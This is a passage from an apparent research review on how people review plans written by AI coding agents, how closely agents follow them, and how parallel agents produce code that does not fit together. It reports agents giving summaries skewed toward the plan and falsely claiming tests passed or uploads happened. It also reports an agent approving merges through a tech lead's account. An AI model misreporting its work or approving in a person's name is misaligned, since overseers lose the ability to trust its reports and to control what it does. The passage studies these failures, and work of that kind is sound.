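The issues were often very short, too. In an earlier test on 369 completed Atlassian issues, without any human help, the planner found exactly the right files for only 15%. On a public set of programming problems with much longer descriptions, it did so for 84%. An engineer who knows the project can add the missing information during review, but 14 people in the survey complained about the effort of writing detailed descriptions. Another complaint, also from 14 people, was that it was hard to return to an earlier stage, so an engineer who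 discovered from the code that the plan was wrong could not easily change it.

These rates are from 2024 and a model that is now long out of date. Atlassian's later post *Introducing HULA* reports about 900 merged pull requests, but no newer approval rate to compare with the trial's.

Approval figures may also count decisions that no person made. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a financial technology startup that required someone other than the code's author to approve each change. In 71 of 263 merges, the only approval came from an agent using the technical lead's account. Those approvals were for code, but an agent with access to a person's account could approve a plan the same way.

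### Newer experiments with planning tools

Several experiments from 2026 test parts of the question. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) compares a new assistant, Aporia, with Claude Code's way of planning. Each participant used both on programming tasks. In one task, any logged-in user could see every paper on a website, and the participant had to add rules about who could see which paper. The request didn't specify the rules, so somebody had to decide what they should be. The experiment tests whether developers discover such decisions and understand the code that the agent writes. Both matter for plan review, but the experiment doesn't count the errors that review prevents.

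*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026) compares two versions of a spreadsheet agent, one that plans first and one that acts immediately. Participants had 15 minutes for a task with each version. They could edit individual steps in the plan and run only part of it. According to the paper's comparison, Claude Code, Cursor, Cline and the agent in VS Code offered neither control, though Claude Code does let users edit the plan as text, which the comparison evidently doesn't count. Running part of the plan might have prevented the failure in the currency errand, because the user could have seen that step 2 performed only one transaction and then changed the plan. One of He and colleagues' participants suggested working this way, alternating between planning and testing.

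*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) comes closest in method to a study of plan review. Participants had a coding agent write short Python functions, and the researchers controlled whether the code contained a defect and whether the displayed tests revealed it. When the tests passed despite a defect, participants could find it only by reading the code, thinking about the requirements or running extra tests. A missing unit in a plan is a similar kind of defect, but the experiment's defects were in code, so it doesn't measure how well people find them in plans.

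### What carries over to a coordinator's plan

The exact flaw in the currency errand probably wouldn't arise with a current coding agent, which would very likely carry out both transactions in a step that contains two. The figure of one reader in nine is therefore weak evidence of how many flaws a programmer would catch in a plan for code.

A reviewer needs to know how the agents will use the plan. "Record the refund amount" looks complete if you imagine one careful programmer doing the whole job, but risky if you know that three agents will each interpret it alone. Even a programmer who understands money and databases may miss this if they don't know how the tool briefs its agents.

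Programmers would probably do less damage to good plans than the crowdworkers did. They can ask the agent why a step is there before they delete it, and they usually know the code. But a wrong edit to a coordinator's plan can mislead several agents. If the owner changes the plan to say refunds are in euros when the payment company expects cents, and the coordinator copies this into every brief, A, B and C will all make the same mistake. Their code will still fit together, and any tests they write from the plan may pass.

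Agents don't reliably correct such mistakes. *SWE-Touch* (2026) tests coding agents on tasks in which a user's edit to the code conflicts with what the task requires. Models sometimes failed with the edit on tasks they had solved without it. For three of the models, MiniMax M2.7, MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the conflict was still there at the end of more than 70% of these failed runs. Models that more often changed or removed the user's edit tended to lose less performance. Agents might treat a sentence in a plan differently from a line of code, but a plan that a person has edited and approved seems, if anything, harder for them to overrule.

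### The missing experiment

A direct test would give programmers a real codebase and a set of plans written by a coordinator, each for several workers. Some plans would contain a visible mistake, such as deleting refunded orders. Others would leave out something the workers need to agree on, such as the unit of money, and the rest would be sound. The programmers would not know which plans were which. One group would edit the plans directly, and another would send comments to the coordinator. A further set of plans would go to the workers without review.

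The same coordinator and workers would then build from every version of the plan, and hidden tests would check the merged programs. Agents can produce different code from the same plan, so the researchers should run each version several times to avoid crediting a programmer's edit with a success that was due to luck. They should also save the workers' briefs to see whether a failed correction was wrong or never reached the workers.

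The experiment would need to be fairly large. If half of the programs passed the tests without review and 65% passed with it, the researchers would need about 170 plans in each group to detect that difference reliably by the usual statistical standards. Each programmer could review several plans, but the total would then have to be somewhat higher because results from the same person are not fully independent.

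The comparison should also keep review time equal. If a programmer takes 20 minutes to review a plan, another group should spend 20 minutes reviewing the merged code, because programmers choose between the two at work.

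## Whether agents carry out the plan that was approved

Approving a plan protects the owner of the web shop only if the agents follow it. A plan is usually just text in an agent's conversation, and the program that runs the agent carries out whatever action the model writes next, whether or not it matches the plan.

### Why an agent drifts

Suppose the approved plan tells agent B to refuse a second refund for the same order. B writes that check and runs the tests, and one fails because the test refunds an order twice. The newest text in B's conversation is now an error message, which B could clear by deleting the check. If B only responds to that message, it can abandon the plan without weighing it against an alternative.

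The plan also becomes a smaller part of what the model reads as the conversation grows. A half-page plan is about 400 tokens, or 0.4% of a 100,000-token conversation. By then a summary may have replaced the plan, and a worker agent may never have received the plan, only its brief.

A model that has learned in training to fix bugs in a certain order may also keep to that order regardless of the plan. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) suggest that both the growing conversation and these learned habits may cause agents to drift from the plan. They tested this idea by changing the plan, removing it and repeating it during the work.

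### Scoring a run against a plan

Liu and colleagues used SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, mainly on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects with tests that check each repair. SWE-agent's standard instructions contain a plan with four phases:

- **Navigation:** find and read the relevant code.
- **Reproduction:** write a test that fails because of the bug.
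- **Patch:** change the code.
- **Validation:** test the change.

This plan is the same for every bug, and no person approves it. There were 21,120 runs across four language models and eight versions of the plan. A program labelled each action with its phase. For example, it labelled writing a new test as reproduction before the first change to the code and as validation afterwards. It labelled running the project's existing tests as outside the plan.

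The score for a run combines three numbers. Coverage is the share of planned phases that occur at all. Order is the share that occur in the right sequence, going by when each first appears. Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of distinct phases, including any the agent added.

Compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

A run with all four phases in order scores 1. If the agent also runs the existing tests, fidelity falls to 4/5 and compliance to 0.93. An agent that reads some code, changes it and submits it without any test scores 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, which gives a compliance of 0.63. A moderate score can therefore belong to a run that skipped half the plan. The score also covers only kinds of activity, so an agent that stored euros where the plan required cents could still score 1.

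The models departed from the plan in different ways:

| Model | Usual departures | Compliance of successful runs, compared with failed ones |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | Adds activities, such as running existing tests | Higher (p = 0.00001) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Skips phases and changes their order | Higher (p = 0.032) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Skips phases and changes their order | Slightly higher, possibly by chance (p = 0.60) |
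| GPT-5 mini | Skips reproduction, runs existing tests | Lower, possibly by chance (p = 0.285) |

For two of the four models, runs that followed the plan clearly succeeded more often. Such comparisons can mislead, though. GPT-5 mini, for example, tended to skip reproducing easy bugs and to follow the plan on hard ones, so its most compliant runs were also the most likely to fail.

### What happened when the plan changed

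Changing the plan gives better evidence than comparing runs. When Liu and colleagues removed the plan, all four models fixed fewer bugs. The drop was largest for the two DeepSeek models, although they had followed the plan less closely than Devstral-small, which suggests that a plan can help an agent that follows it only partly.

Removing a single step from the plan often did more harm than removing the whole plan. Every model fixed fewer bugs without the reproduction step, although Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often reproduced the bug anyway, out of habit. Removing the validation step had little effect on DeepSeek-V3 but made GPT-5 mini much worse, because GPT-5 mini relied on that step to find and repair its own bad patches. The results for DeepSeek-R1 are hard to interpret because, without the reproduction step, it produced badly formatted tool calls in 349 runs, many of which broke down.

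A person who deletes a step that looks unnecessary may therefore do more damage than they expect. Changing the order of steps may have no effect, since Devstral-small usually still reproduced the bug first when the plan put patching before reproducing it.

Liu and colleagues also repeated the plan in the conversation every five steps. With these reminders, all four models fixed more bugs, which fits the idea that a plan has less influence as the conversation grows. But measured compliance rose only for DeepSeek-V3. For the other three, the reminders may have kept the agent on the right bug without changing which phases it went through.

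All four models came out before 2026, and some may have been trained on these bugs. Compliance was 13% lower on average on SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection whose bugs are less likely to be in the training data, though that comparison used only 31 bugs.

### Plans that agents write for themselves

SWE-agent's plan came from its developers. In the tools with a plan checkpoint, an agent normally writes the plan, and it might follow its own plan more closely. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three newer models write a plan for each bug in SWE-bench Verified and then work freely. A checking program counted a run as faithful only if every step it could check happened in the stated order, though it allowed extra actions in between.

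By this strict standard, DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed its plan in 25% of runs, Qwen3.6-35B in 24% and Gemma-4-26B in 12%. The models generally followed longer plans less often. Qwen3.6-35B followed 22% of plans with four or five steps, 14% of those with six or seven, and 6% of those with eight to ten.

Those three figures are close to what would happen if each step independently had a 73% chance of being carried out at its planned position. An average plan of 4.5 steps would then be completed as written 24% of the time (0.73^4.5), one of 6.5 steps 13% and one of nine steps 6%. The fit is rough, but it suggests that an agent can carry out most of its steps and still rarely complete a long plan as written.

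Oota and colleagues also replaced the freely working agent with programs that enforce the plan's structure. The type of program that generally did best on these bugs works like a coordinator with its workers. Enforcement raised the share of bugs fixed from 36% to 44%, but these programs also changed how the agent planned, so better adherence may not explain the whole gain.

### Standing rules in real projects

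Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, studied the standing instructions that developers keep in files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, which the coding tool loads at the start of every session. These instructions are general rules, for example about how to name functions, rather than approved plans. Agents may follow a plan more closely than these rules because it concerns one job and they usually receive it just before starting.

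Voria and colleagues had a language model write a small checking script for each rule, then ran the scripts on real changes by GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Codex. They could check 2,053 rules this way. The average rule had a compliance rate of 59.8%, but few rules were anywhere near that average:

| How often agents followed the rule | Rules | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In every change checked | 1,116 | 54.4% |
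| In some changes | 171 | 8.3% |
| In none | 766 | 37.3% |

If this split is real, seeing an agent obey one rule is little evidence that it will obey another. When an owner adds "store money in whole cents" to the file, the agent's tidy function names don't show that it follows the new rule.

The split is probably less sharp than it looks. Half of the rules had three or fewer changes to check, and a rule with only one change can score only 0% or 100%. But among rules with at least five changes, 86% were still at an extreme. Errors in the scripts are a bigger worry, because one researcher examined 94 scripts by hand and found that only 67 tested the rule correctly. The most common mistake was to treat an example from the rule as a requirement, which can make a script report a failure almost every time. Many scripts also report success when a change contains nothing relevant, though a filter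 removed most such cases. Both mistakes would move rules' scores toward the extremes.

Agents followed rules about how to write code more often than rules about testing, with average compliance of 64% and 49%. Copilot followed its rules more often than Claude Code did (66% against 52%), but their projects had different rules, so these figures are not a fair comparison of the products.

Many instructions were impossible to check from the code. For example, the finished files don't show whether an agent followed an instruction to run the linter, a program that looks for likely mistakes. To check any step in a plan that leaves no trace in the code, a person needs a record of the agent's actions.

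### What the final summary leaves out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared what coding agents did with what they wrote before and after the work. The study covered 5,851 sessions in which real developers used coding agents, mostly Claude Code. In 2,646 of them, the agent had stated a plan that the researchers could compare with its actions. On average, agents abandoned 27.7% of the planned steps.

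That figure depends on a coarse comparison, because the researchers sorted all steps into just six types, such as reading, writing and running commands. An agent that planned to edit the payment code and edited the login page instead would count as having followed its plan, so the real share of abandoned steps may be higher. Another error inflates the share. A language model extracted the steps from the agents' text, and about one in five of the steps checked by hand were not actually there.

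A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical final summary made four claims. On average, the summary referred to about 9% of the actions. Any readable summary omits most of a long log, so these omissions matter less than whether the summary errs toward the plan. When the agent followed its plan, the summary resembled what the agent had done. The further the agent departed from the plan, the more the summary resembled the plan instead (a correlation of 0.55). The method may account for part of this correlation, because a log with few matching actions raises both measures. The correlation remained when the researchers controlled for the lengths of the plan, log and summary.

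In some cases, agents clearly made false claims about their work. One wrote "All tests pass" after a session in which it had searched the test files but never run a test. Another reported that it had uploaded its changes, but the log contained no upload. It is unknown how common such claims are. The researchers used a model to judge claims, but its verdicts agreed poorly with their own reading, so they drew no conclusion from them.

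A summary that makes the work sound closer to the plan than it was is a problem for developers who treat an approved plan as proof of the work. It reassures them most in the sessions they have most reason to check. A coordinator that relies on its workers' reports has the same problem.

### How far a plan determines the code

An agent that keeps the whole plan in view still has a lot to decide. In *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had one model write a plan for a short programming problem and another write the program in a single attempt. The coder received the problem and the plan together, so the plan could not get lost in a long conversation. The table shows the percentage of 175 problems solved by some of the planner-coder pairs.

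| Model writing the code | No plan | Plan by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Plan by GPT-5.6-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 65.7 | 60.0 | 66.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 65.1 | 56.6 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.7 | 50.7 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 42.7 | 50.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18.9 | 28.0 | 26.1 |

Results depend on both the plan and the model that writes the code. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 72% of the problems with GPT-5.6-Sol's plans and 51% with its own. Given the same GPT-5.6-Sol plans, different coding models solved between 26% and 73% of the problems. Wang and colleagues describe one case in which Qwen3-8B wrote a sound plan but failed to turn it into a correct program, while another small model succeeded with the same plan.

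The three strongest coders all did worse with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's plans than with no plan, probably because they followed a poor plan instead of finding a better solution themselves. The differences were smaller on a second set of problems, and none of the tasks involved a large codebase or several workers. Still, the results suggest that adherence to a plan should not be a goal in itself.

### Drift and correction

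When an agent departs from the approved plan, it may lose something the person wanted (harmful drift), or it may serve the person's goal better because of something it has learned (a sensible correction). Measures of adherence count both as departures.

Agent B's deletion of the check could correct a mistake in the plan or introduce a bug, and the code change would be the same in both cases. The failing test may represent a customer who returns two items from one order on different days. That customer is owed two refunds, so the plan was wrong to forbid the second. Or the test's author may have carelessly reused an order number, in which case deleting the check lets customers collect the same refund twice.

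There is evidence that agents fail both by following a plan and by departing from it, often enough to matter. Liu and colleagues found some bugs that models fixed consistently only without the plan. In the cases they inspected, an agent that followed the plan wrote a faulty test for the bug and then kept adjusting its patch to pass that test. *Wink* (2026) reviews runs that users marked with a "Dislike" button and describes agents that ignored constraints or edited files unrelated to the request.

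Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that departing from the plan did not predict whether the developer later changed or removed the agent's code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.35). Harmful and useful departures may have cancelled out, or the six types of action may have been too coarse to pick up the harmful ones.

Developers' reactions are also an imperfect guide. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 real sessions, counts an unrequested action as misalignment only if the developer visibly objected. This avoids counting welcome initiative as misalignment, but it misses unrequested actions that the developer never noticed, such as deleting a check.

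To judge a departure, a person would need a tool that shows:

- each approved step beside the logged actions that carried it out, or a gap where there were none
- actions that no step in the plan called for
- what the agent had just read or run when it departed from the plan
- the test or command behind each claim of success, or a warning that there is none
- the other workers' tasks that depend on the changed step

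Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich make similar recommendations for comparing the plan with the log and for checking claims of success. It is harder to establish why an agent departed from the plan. The agent can write an explanation, but the explanation is also generated text, so the tool should also show the original output that prompted the change.

In B's case, the owner would see "refuse a second refund" next to the deleted check and the test that had just failed. Someone who runs a shop knows whether customers return items separately and could settle the question in a minute. But if the owner accepts B's change, agent C may still be building a page that hides the refund button after the first refund.

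## How separate prompts and partial knowledge produce code that does not fit together

Agents can follow the plan and still write code that does not fit together. In the refund example, A, B and C can each follow the instruction "record the refund amount" exactly and together produce a page that shows the customer the wrong figure.

### A refund of $12.50 that appears as $0.12

Agent A stores refunds as whole numbers of cents, a common way to avoid rounding errors. Its function takes an amount, converts it to a whole number and saves it. Agent B sends a customer's refund of $12.50 to the payment company, then passes the amount to A's function in dollars, as 12.50. The function drops everything after the decimal point, as Python's standard conversion does, and saves 12. Agent C also assumes cents, so its page divides the stored number by 100 and shows $0.12. The customer gets the right amount,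 but the shop's records understate the refund by $12.38.

Each agent tested its work before the merge. None had the others' code, so each wrote a stand-in for it, called a mock.

| Agent | Unit it assumes | Stand-in for the missing code | Result of its own test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cents | An invented request to save 1250 | Reads back 1250 and passes |
| B | Dollars | A fake save function that accepts any number | The fake receives 12.50, so the test passes |
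| C | Cents | An invented database entry of 1250 | The page shows $12.50, so the test passes |

The stand-ins repeat the assumptions of the agents that wrote them, so the tests can't reveal that the assumptions differ.

The failure happened because each agent made its own decision about something the plan had left open. Neither unit is wrong on its own, so a reviewer who reads one worker's code at a time would find nothing to correct. A's silent conversion also hid the mismatch. If A's function had accepted only whole numbers, the first real refund would have failed with an error, which is much easier to trace than a wrong amount.

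### Decisions that nobody announces

In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, uses this kind of failure to argue against parallel workers. His example is a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. One worker gets the background and the pipes, and another gets the bird. The first builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., the second builds a bird that moves nothing like the original, and the coordinator has to combine the results of two misunderstandings.

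According to Yan, sending both workers the user's original request would not be enough, because the coordinator has also learned things from later messages and its own exploration. He recommends sharing an agent's full history, but the two workers still can't see each other's work in progress. Yan warns that "actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results". For example, the workers may use different visual styles for the bird and the background.

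The refund failure is of this second kind. Codex apparently copies the coordinator's conversation to its workers by default, but that wouldn't have helped, because the coordinator never chose a unit either.

Yan prefers a single agent that works through the job in order, with a second model to condense the history when it gets too long, though he admits that the condensing is hard to get right. He draws on one company's experience and gives no measurements. He also expected his advice to become outdated, and some of it has. In June 2025 he noted that Claude Code never ran a worker in parallel with its coordinator, but it can now run 16 workers at once.

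### When agents choose alike and when they don't

Agents often decide the same way when nobody tells them what to do, although the argument assumes they will decide differently. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked four agents, two Claude models in Claude Code and two GPT models in Codex, to add a feature to a small task-management program. The request left six choices open, which the researchers tested one at a time. One was whether to return a task's ID as a number or as text, and the hidden tests accepted both.

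When the program contained no similar code to copy, all four agents favoured the same option for each choice in 359 of 360 runs. If A, B and C behaved like that, they would all pick the same unit, and the gap in the plan would do no harm.

Real projects contain plenty of code to copy, though. When all the existing code did the opposite of what the agents preferred, they followed it, again in 359 of 360 runs. When the existing code was inconsistent, they followed the part they were extending. The program had three files for tasks and three for projects, and the new feature belonged with the tasks. Agents adopted the less usual form in 96% of runs when only the task files used it, and in 4% when only the project files did.

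In all 45 runs with one of the Claude models, the project files were in the agent's context. In 22 of those runs, the agent discussed the mismatch and still followed the task files, so it hadn't simply overlooked the project files.

The refund error could have arisen this way. The shop's older tables may store amounts in cents while its payment module uses dollars, and the code that converts between them may be in a file that none of the three agents opened. Agent A follows the tables and uses cents, while agent B follows the payment module and uses dollars. Each agent's code matches the code around it, so a reviewer who checks for that consistency would approve both.

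A written rule that named the desired form and gave it priority over existing code succeeded in 59 of 60 runs, even though all the existing code used a different form. A code example without such a rule succeeded in 38 of 60, and agents without any guidance never chose the desired form. The rule worked equally well from a CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md file. Voria and colleagues measured average compliance of only about 60% for such files. This rule probably did much better because it addressed the exact choice the agent faced and specified what it overrode.

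The instruction "Pass all amounts between modules as whole cents, whatever the existing code does" would therefore probably have prevented the refund error if all three agents had received it.

Zhu and colleagues tested agents one at a time, so it is an inference that parallel workers would agree or disagree in the same way. Even rare disagreements add up over a whole feature. If workers had an independent 95% chance of agreeing on each question and a plan left 20 shared questions open, they would agree on all 20 only 36% of the time (0.95^20).

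### Two agents against one

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) measured how much less often agents succeed when they divide work. The researchers took 34 snapshots of 12 open-source libraries and wrote a set of possible new features for each, 199 in total. Each task consists of two features from the same set. The researchers confirmed that the features in each set are compatible by writing a joint solution that passed all the tests. But the features affect overlapping code, so two programmers who ignored each other would often make conflicting changes. Most of the features are small, and the average is 52 changed lines.

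In the paired condition, each agent sees only its own feature and works in its own copy of the code. The agents can message each other at any time. Afterwards, a program merges their changes, resolves trivial conflicts and runs the hidden tests for both features. In the solo condition, one agent builds both features. The table shows how many of the 652 tasks succeeded.

| Model | One agent builds both | Two agents build one each | Share of successes lost |
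|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) | 27% |

The paper summarizes this result in several ways. In its text, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have a 25% success rate in pairs, about half their solo rate, while its abstract reports an average loss of 30%. The combined counts for all five models give a loss of 46%.

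In a small extra test on 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. Some of that decline is probably unavoidable if each added agent brings a feature that must also work. If every feature had the same independent chance of success, a rate of 69% for two would imply 57% for three and 47% for four. The measured rates are lower, which suggests coordination also got harder.

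These figures probably overstate the loss for a team with a coordinator. Khatua and colleagues chose features that overlap, but a coordinator would try to choose tasks that don't. More importantly, nobody could repair the merged program, because neither agent could run the other's code and the tests that determined the result ran immediately after the merge. CooperBench therefore measures how often the pieces fit on the first attempt, whereas a coordinator that ran the merged program could send a failure back to a worker.

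All five models date from 2025, and newer ones are much better programmers, so the success rates are surely out of date. It's less clear that the gap between solo and paired performance has closed, because coding skill did not predict cooperation among these five. After adjusting for difficulty, MiniMax-M2 kept only 46% of its solo performance in pairs, compared with 68% for the much weaker Qwen3-30B, although Qwen3-30B solved so little alone that its performance had little room to fall.

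### Why talking didn't help

Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. Khatua and colleagues also ran the same tasks with messages switched off. Messages made merge conflicts rarer for most models but made no significant difference to how often the merged program worked.

The agents mostly discussed where to edit. In one task, two agents were extending a function in Jinja, a library that fills in text templates. The function sorts items into groups, such as users by city. One agent was adding a setting for whether "CA" and "ca" belong in the same group, and the other was adding a setting that reverses the order of the groups. They exchanged ten messages with more than 3,000 words and agreed on line numbers in detail.

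The second agent included both settings in its version to avoid a conflict. It then reported that the first setting was on by default, when it should have been off. The first agent had mentioned the right value but never asked the other to confirm it, and neither noticed the difference. Khatua and colleagues conclude that one message with the exact default would have prevented the failure. Similarly, one message specifying cents might have prevented the mismatch between A, B and C.

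The researchers also read 50 failed runs to find out why coordination broke down. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly described its work and the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. The remaining 26% were failures to communicate, such as a direct question that got no answer. More messages alone would not have fixed most of these failures, because the agents hadn't acted on what they had already told each other.

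Isolation may make this worse. An agent that is told "I added the handler at line 50" can't check the claim, because the change is in a copy it can't open. Khatua and colleagues suspect that models have learned to rely on what they can observe, so they give too little weight to a partner's report. The researchers did not test this hypothesis.

A similar result comes from outside programming. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) summarises Silo-Bench, a set of 30 algorithmic tasks in which each agent holds part of the information needed. Over 1,620 experiments, agents organised themselves sensibly and exchanged the right information, but failed to combine it into a correct answer.

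A coordinator faces this problem when the workers report back. A might mention a whole-number column in its report, and B might say that it records each refund after payment. Even if B included the figure 12.50, the coordinator would still have to connect the two reports and notice that the column can't store that amount.

### Partial context inside a single agent

A single agent doing the whole job avoids disagreement between workers, but it may still miss part of the code. *LoLBench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 large changes to real software, including Python and Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many computers. Each agent received a proposal that people had written before the change was made, which described its purpose and general design but gave few details of the code. The average project had 2.4 million lines, and the human developers' solution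 changed about 65 files.

Peng and colleagues tested 28 combinations of six models and five agent programs. The best two, Opus 5 in Claude Code and Opus 5 in mini-SWE-agent, each completed 14% of the changes. The most common problem was that an agent found some of the relevant parts of the code but missed others. Using fixed rules and a language model as judge, the researchers attributed roughly a third of the failures they could analyse to this problem.

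Depending on the combination, agents opened between 46% and 86% of the existing files that the human developers had changed, and edited between 37% and 65% of them. A good solution doesn't have to change the same files as the human one, so not every omission is a mistake. But most solutions failed the tests, which checked only the program's external behavior.

The researchers then gave three of the agents a list of the files in the human solution and a specification of its interfaces. The success rate rose from 14% to 34% for Opus 5 in Claude Code, from 3% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, and from 1% to 17% for DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenCode. The agents got both documents together, so it is unclear which helped more.

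This suggests that detailed plans could help, since a plan could contain both. However, Peng and colleagues took the documents from a finished solution, while a coordinator has to work out the same information before the code exists. The coordinator is also an agent and may open only half of the relevant files. If it never opens the file that converts dollars to cents, it has no reason to mention units in the plan.

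### Conflicts that Git can detect

Researchers have counted how often agents' changes collide in real projects, but mostly for the kind of collision that is easiest to detect. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, distinguish three kinds:

- **Textual conflict:** two changes affect the same lines, or one agent edits a file that the other deletes. Git stops the merge.
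- **Build conflict:** Git combines the changes, but the program no longer compiles. For example, one agent adds a required input to a function while the other writes code that calls the function in the old way.
- **Semantic conflict:** the merged program compiles and runs but does the wrong thing, as in the refund example.

Xu and colleagues looked at pull requests that five coding products opened between December 2024 and July 2025. From each project, they picked one pair of pull requests that had been open at the same time and used Git to merge the two. Of the 747 pairs, 716 were still available to test.

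In a separate study, *AGENTICFLICT*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) merged individual pull requests with the version of the project they were meant to join. The table shows both sets of results.

| What Git merged | Textual conflicts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Two pull requests from the same product | 119 of 601 | 19.8% |
| Two pull requests from different products | 48 of 115 | 41.7% |
| One pull request and its project | 29,609 of 107,026 | 27.7% |

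In a follow-up, *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, the same three researchers (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026) checked whether agents from different companies get in each other's way, as the second row seems to suggest. In 60 projects that had both same-product and different-product pairs, the conflict rates were 28% and 43% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.078). The researchers no longer claim that mixing products causes more conflicts.

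They also found that in 79 of the 167 conflicting pairs, the two agents had changed no file in common. These conflicts can arise because the branches started from different versions of the project. Git compares both branches with the last version they share, so it also picks up other people's changes that only one branch contains. The researchers managed to rebuild 48 of the 79 pairs from a common starting point, and all 48 then merged cleanly. A coordinator's workers normally start from the same version, as A, B and C do, so their conflict rate may be well below 20%.

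Ogenrwot and Businge counted only pull requests that the project had not accepted, so their conflict rate may be higher than the rate for all agent-written changes. They also found that the rate rose with the size of the change, from about 10% at around two lines to almost 30% at around 25 lines, and then levelled off at about a third.

### What these counts miss

Every study that counts textual conflicts would record the merge of the three refund tasks as a success. Xu and colleagues therefore describe their rates as lower bounds on all the conflicts between pull requests. If t is the share of merges with a textual conflict and s is the share of the clean merges that turn out to be broken, then:

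Share of merges that fail = t + (1 − t)·s

None of these studies of real pull requests measured s. With t at 19.8% and a made-up value of 10% for s, the total would be 27.8%.

CooperBench includes cases where the agents' code merged without conflicts but didn't work. In one task, two agents were changing how a program loads photos. They agreed that it should correct a photo's rotation before cropping it, but the correction was missing from the merged code, and the picture in the test had its width and height swapped. In another task, one agent changed a function to take a list of files, while its partner kept writing code for a single file. The merged program treated the whole list as one file name and couldn't find it.

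Somebody has to build and run the merged program to detect such failures. The checks below would give different results for the refund feature.

| Check | Does it catch the refund error? |
|---|---|
| Git's merge | No, because the agents edited different files |
| Compiler or type checker | Only if A's function declares that it takes whole numbers and the tool checks B's call against that |
| The tests that A, B and C wrote | No, because each still uses its own stand-in |
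| A test that refunds $12.50 and reads the customer's page | Yes |

The third row is the easiest to overlook. The coordinator can truthfully report that all tests pass on the merged code, although no test has sent a real amount from B's code to A's. The last test works because it uses all three real parts, with a stand-in only for the payment company, and because it takes its expected answer from what the owner wants the customer to see, not from the plan.

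### Deciding what to check first

Thorough checks take time, and the number of pairs that could clash grows quickly. Three workers form three pairs, while 20 form 190. Subramanian and colleagues propose using predictions to decide which pairs to check first, but declaring that a pair fits only after an actual check. Their best predictor used information such as which files had changed in each branch's history. Merging the third of pairs that it ranked as riskiest revealed 83% of the textual conflicts.

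Ranking the pairs saves little time for textual conflicts alone, because Git tests a pair in a median of 0.02 seconds, and the researchers recommend testing them all. Ranking could be more useful for slow checks, such as building a large program and running its tests. They suggest a sequence in which Git merges the text, a compiler builds the program, tests run it, and a final check compares its behaviour with a specification. Passing one stage would never count as passing the next. They evaluated only the first stage, so the benefit for semantic conflicts is untested.

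Checking pairs would also help locate the refund error. A and C both use cents, so their code works together. The error occurs where B passes the amount to A, but it shows up only on C's page. Someone who sees $0.12 there would probably start by changing C's code, which would leave the wrong number in the database for other parts of the shop to use.

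## How one error spreads through a team of agents

If the shop stores a refund as 12 instead of 1250, the error can affect more than one page. If the owner later asks for a monthly report of refunds, Agent D adds up the amounts in the refund table and gets a total that is far too low. D's code is correct, and D has no reason to doubt a table that already exists and has passing tests.

Errors can build up in a team in three ways:

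- Several workers make separate mistakes, any one of which is enough to break the program.
- The coordinator's plan contains a mistake, and every worker receives a copy of it.
- One worker produces something wrong and another builds on it, as D does.

### Separate mistakes add up

Suppose five workers each get their part wrong 5% of the time, independently, and the program works only if all five parts are right. All five are right 77.4% of the time (0.95^5), so the team fails 22.6% of the time, 4.5 times as often as one worker.

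The multiple compares the failure rate of a whole program with that of one of its five parts. A single agent that wrote all five parts, with the same 5% chance of error on each, would also fail 22.6% of the time, so dividing the job has added no errors so far.

Splitting the work among agents adds interfaces between parts that different agents wrote. Five workers form ten pairs. If each worker's part has a 95% chance of being correct, each pair shares an interface, and 3% of interfaces don't match, the program works only 57% of the time (0.95^5 × 0.97^10). A single agent can also write two parts that don't match, but it has at least seen both.

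A coordinator that checks the work can remove some of these errors. The last column of the table below shows the error amplification factor, which is the team's failure rate divided by the 22.6% failure rate of a single agent that writes all five parts and matches its own interfaces perfectly.

| Possible errors | What the coordinator catches | Program works | Error amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
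| Workers' mistakes | Nothing | 77.4% | 1.0 |
| Workers' mistakes | 60% | 90.4% | 0.4 |
| Workers' mistakes and mismatched interfaces | Nothing | 57.1% | 1.9 |
| Workers' mistakes and mismatched interfaces | 60% of the mistakes, none of the mismatches | 66.7% | 1.5 |
| Workers' mistakes and mismatched interfaces | 60% of both | 80.1% | 0.9 |

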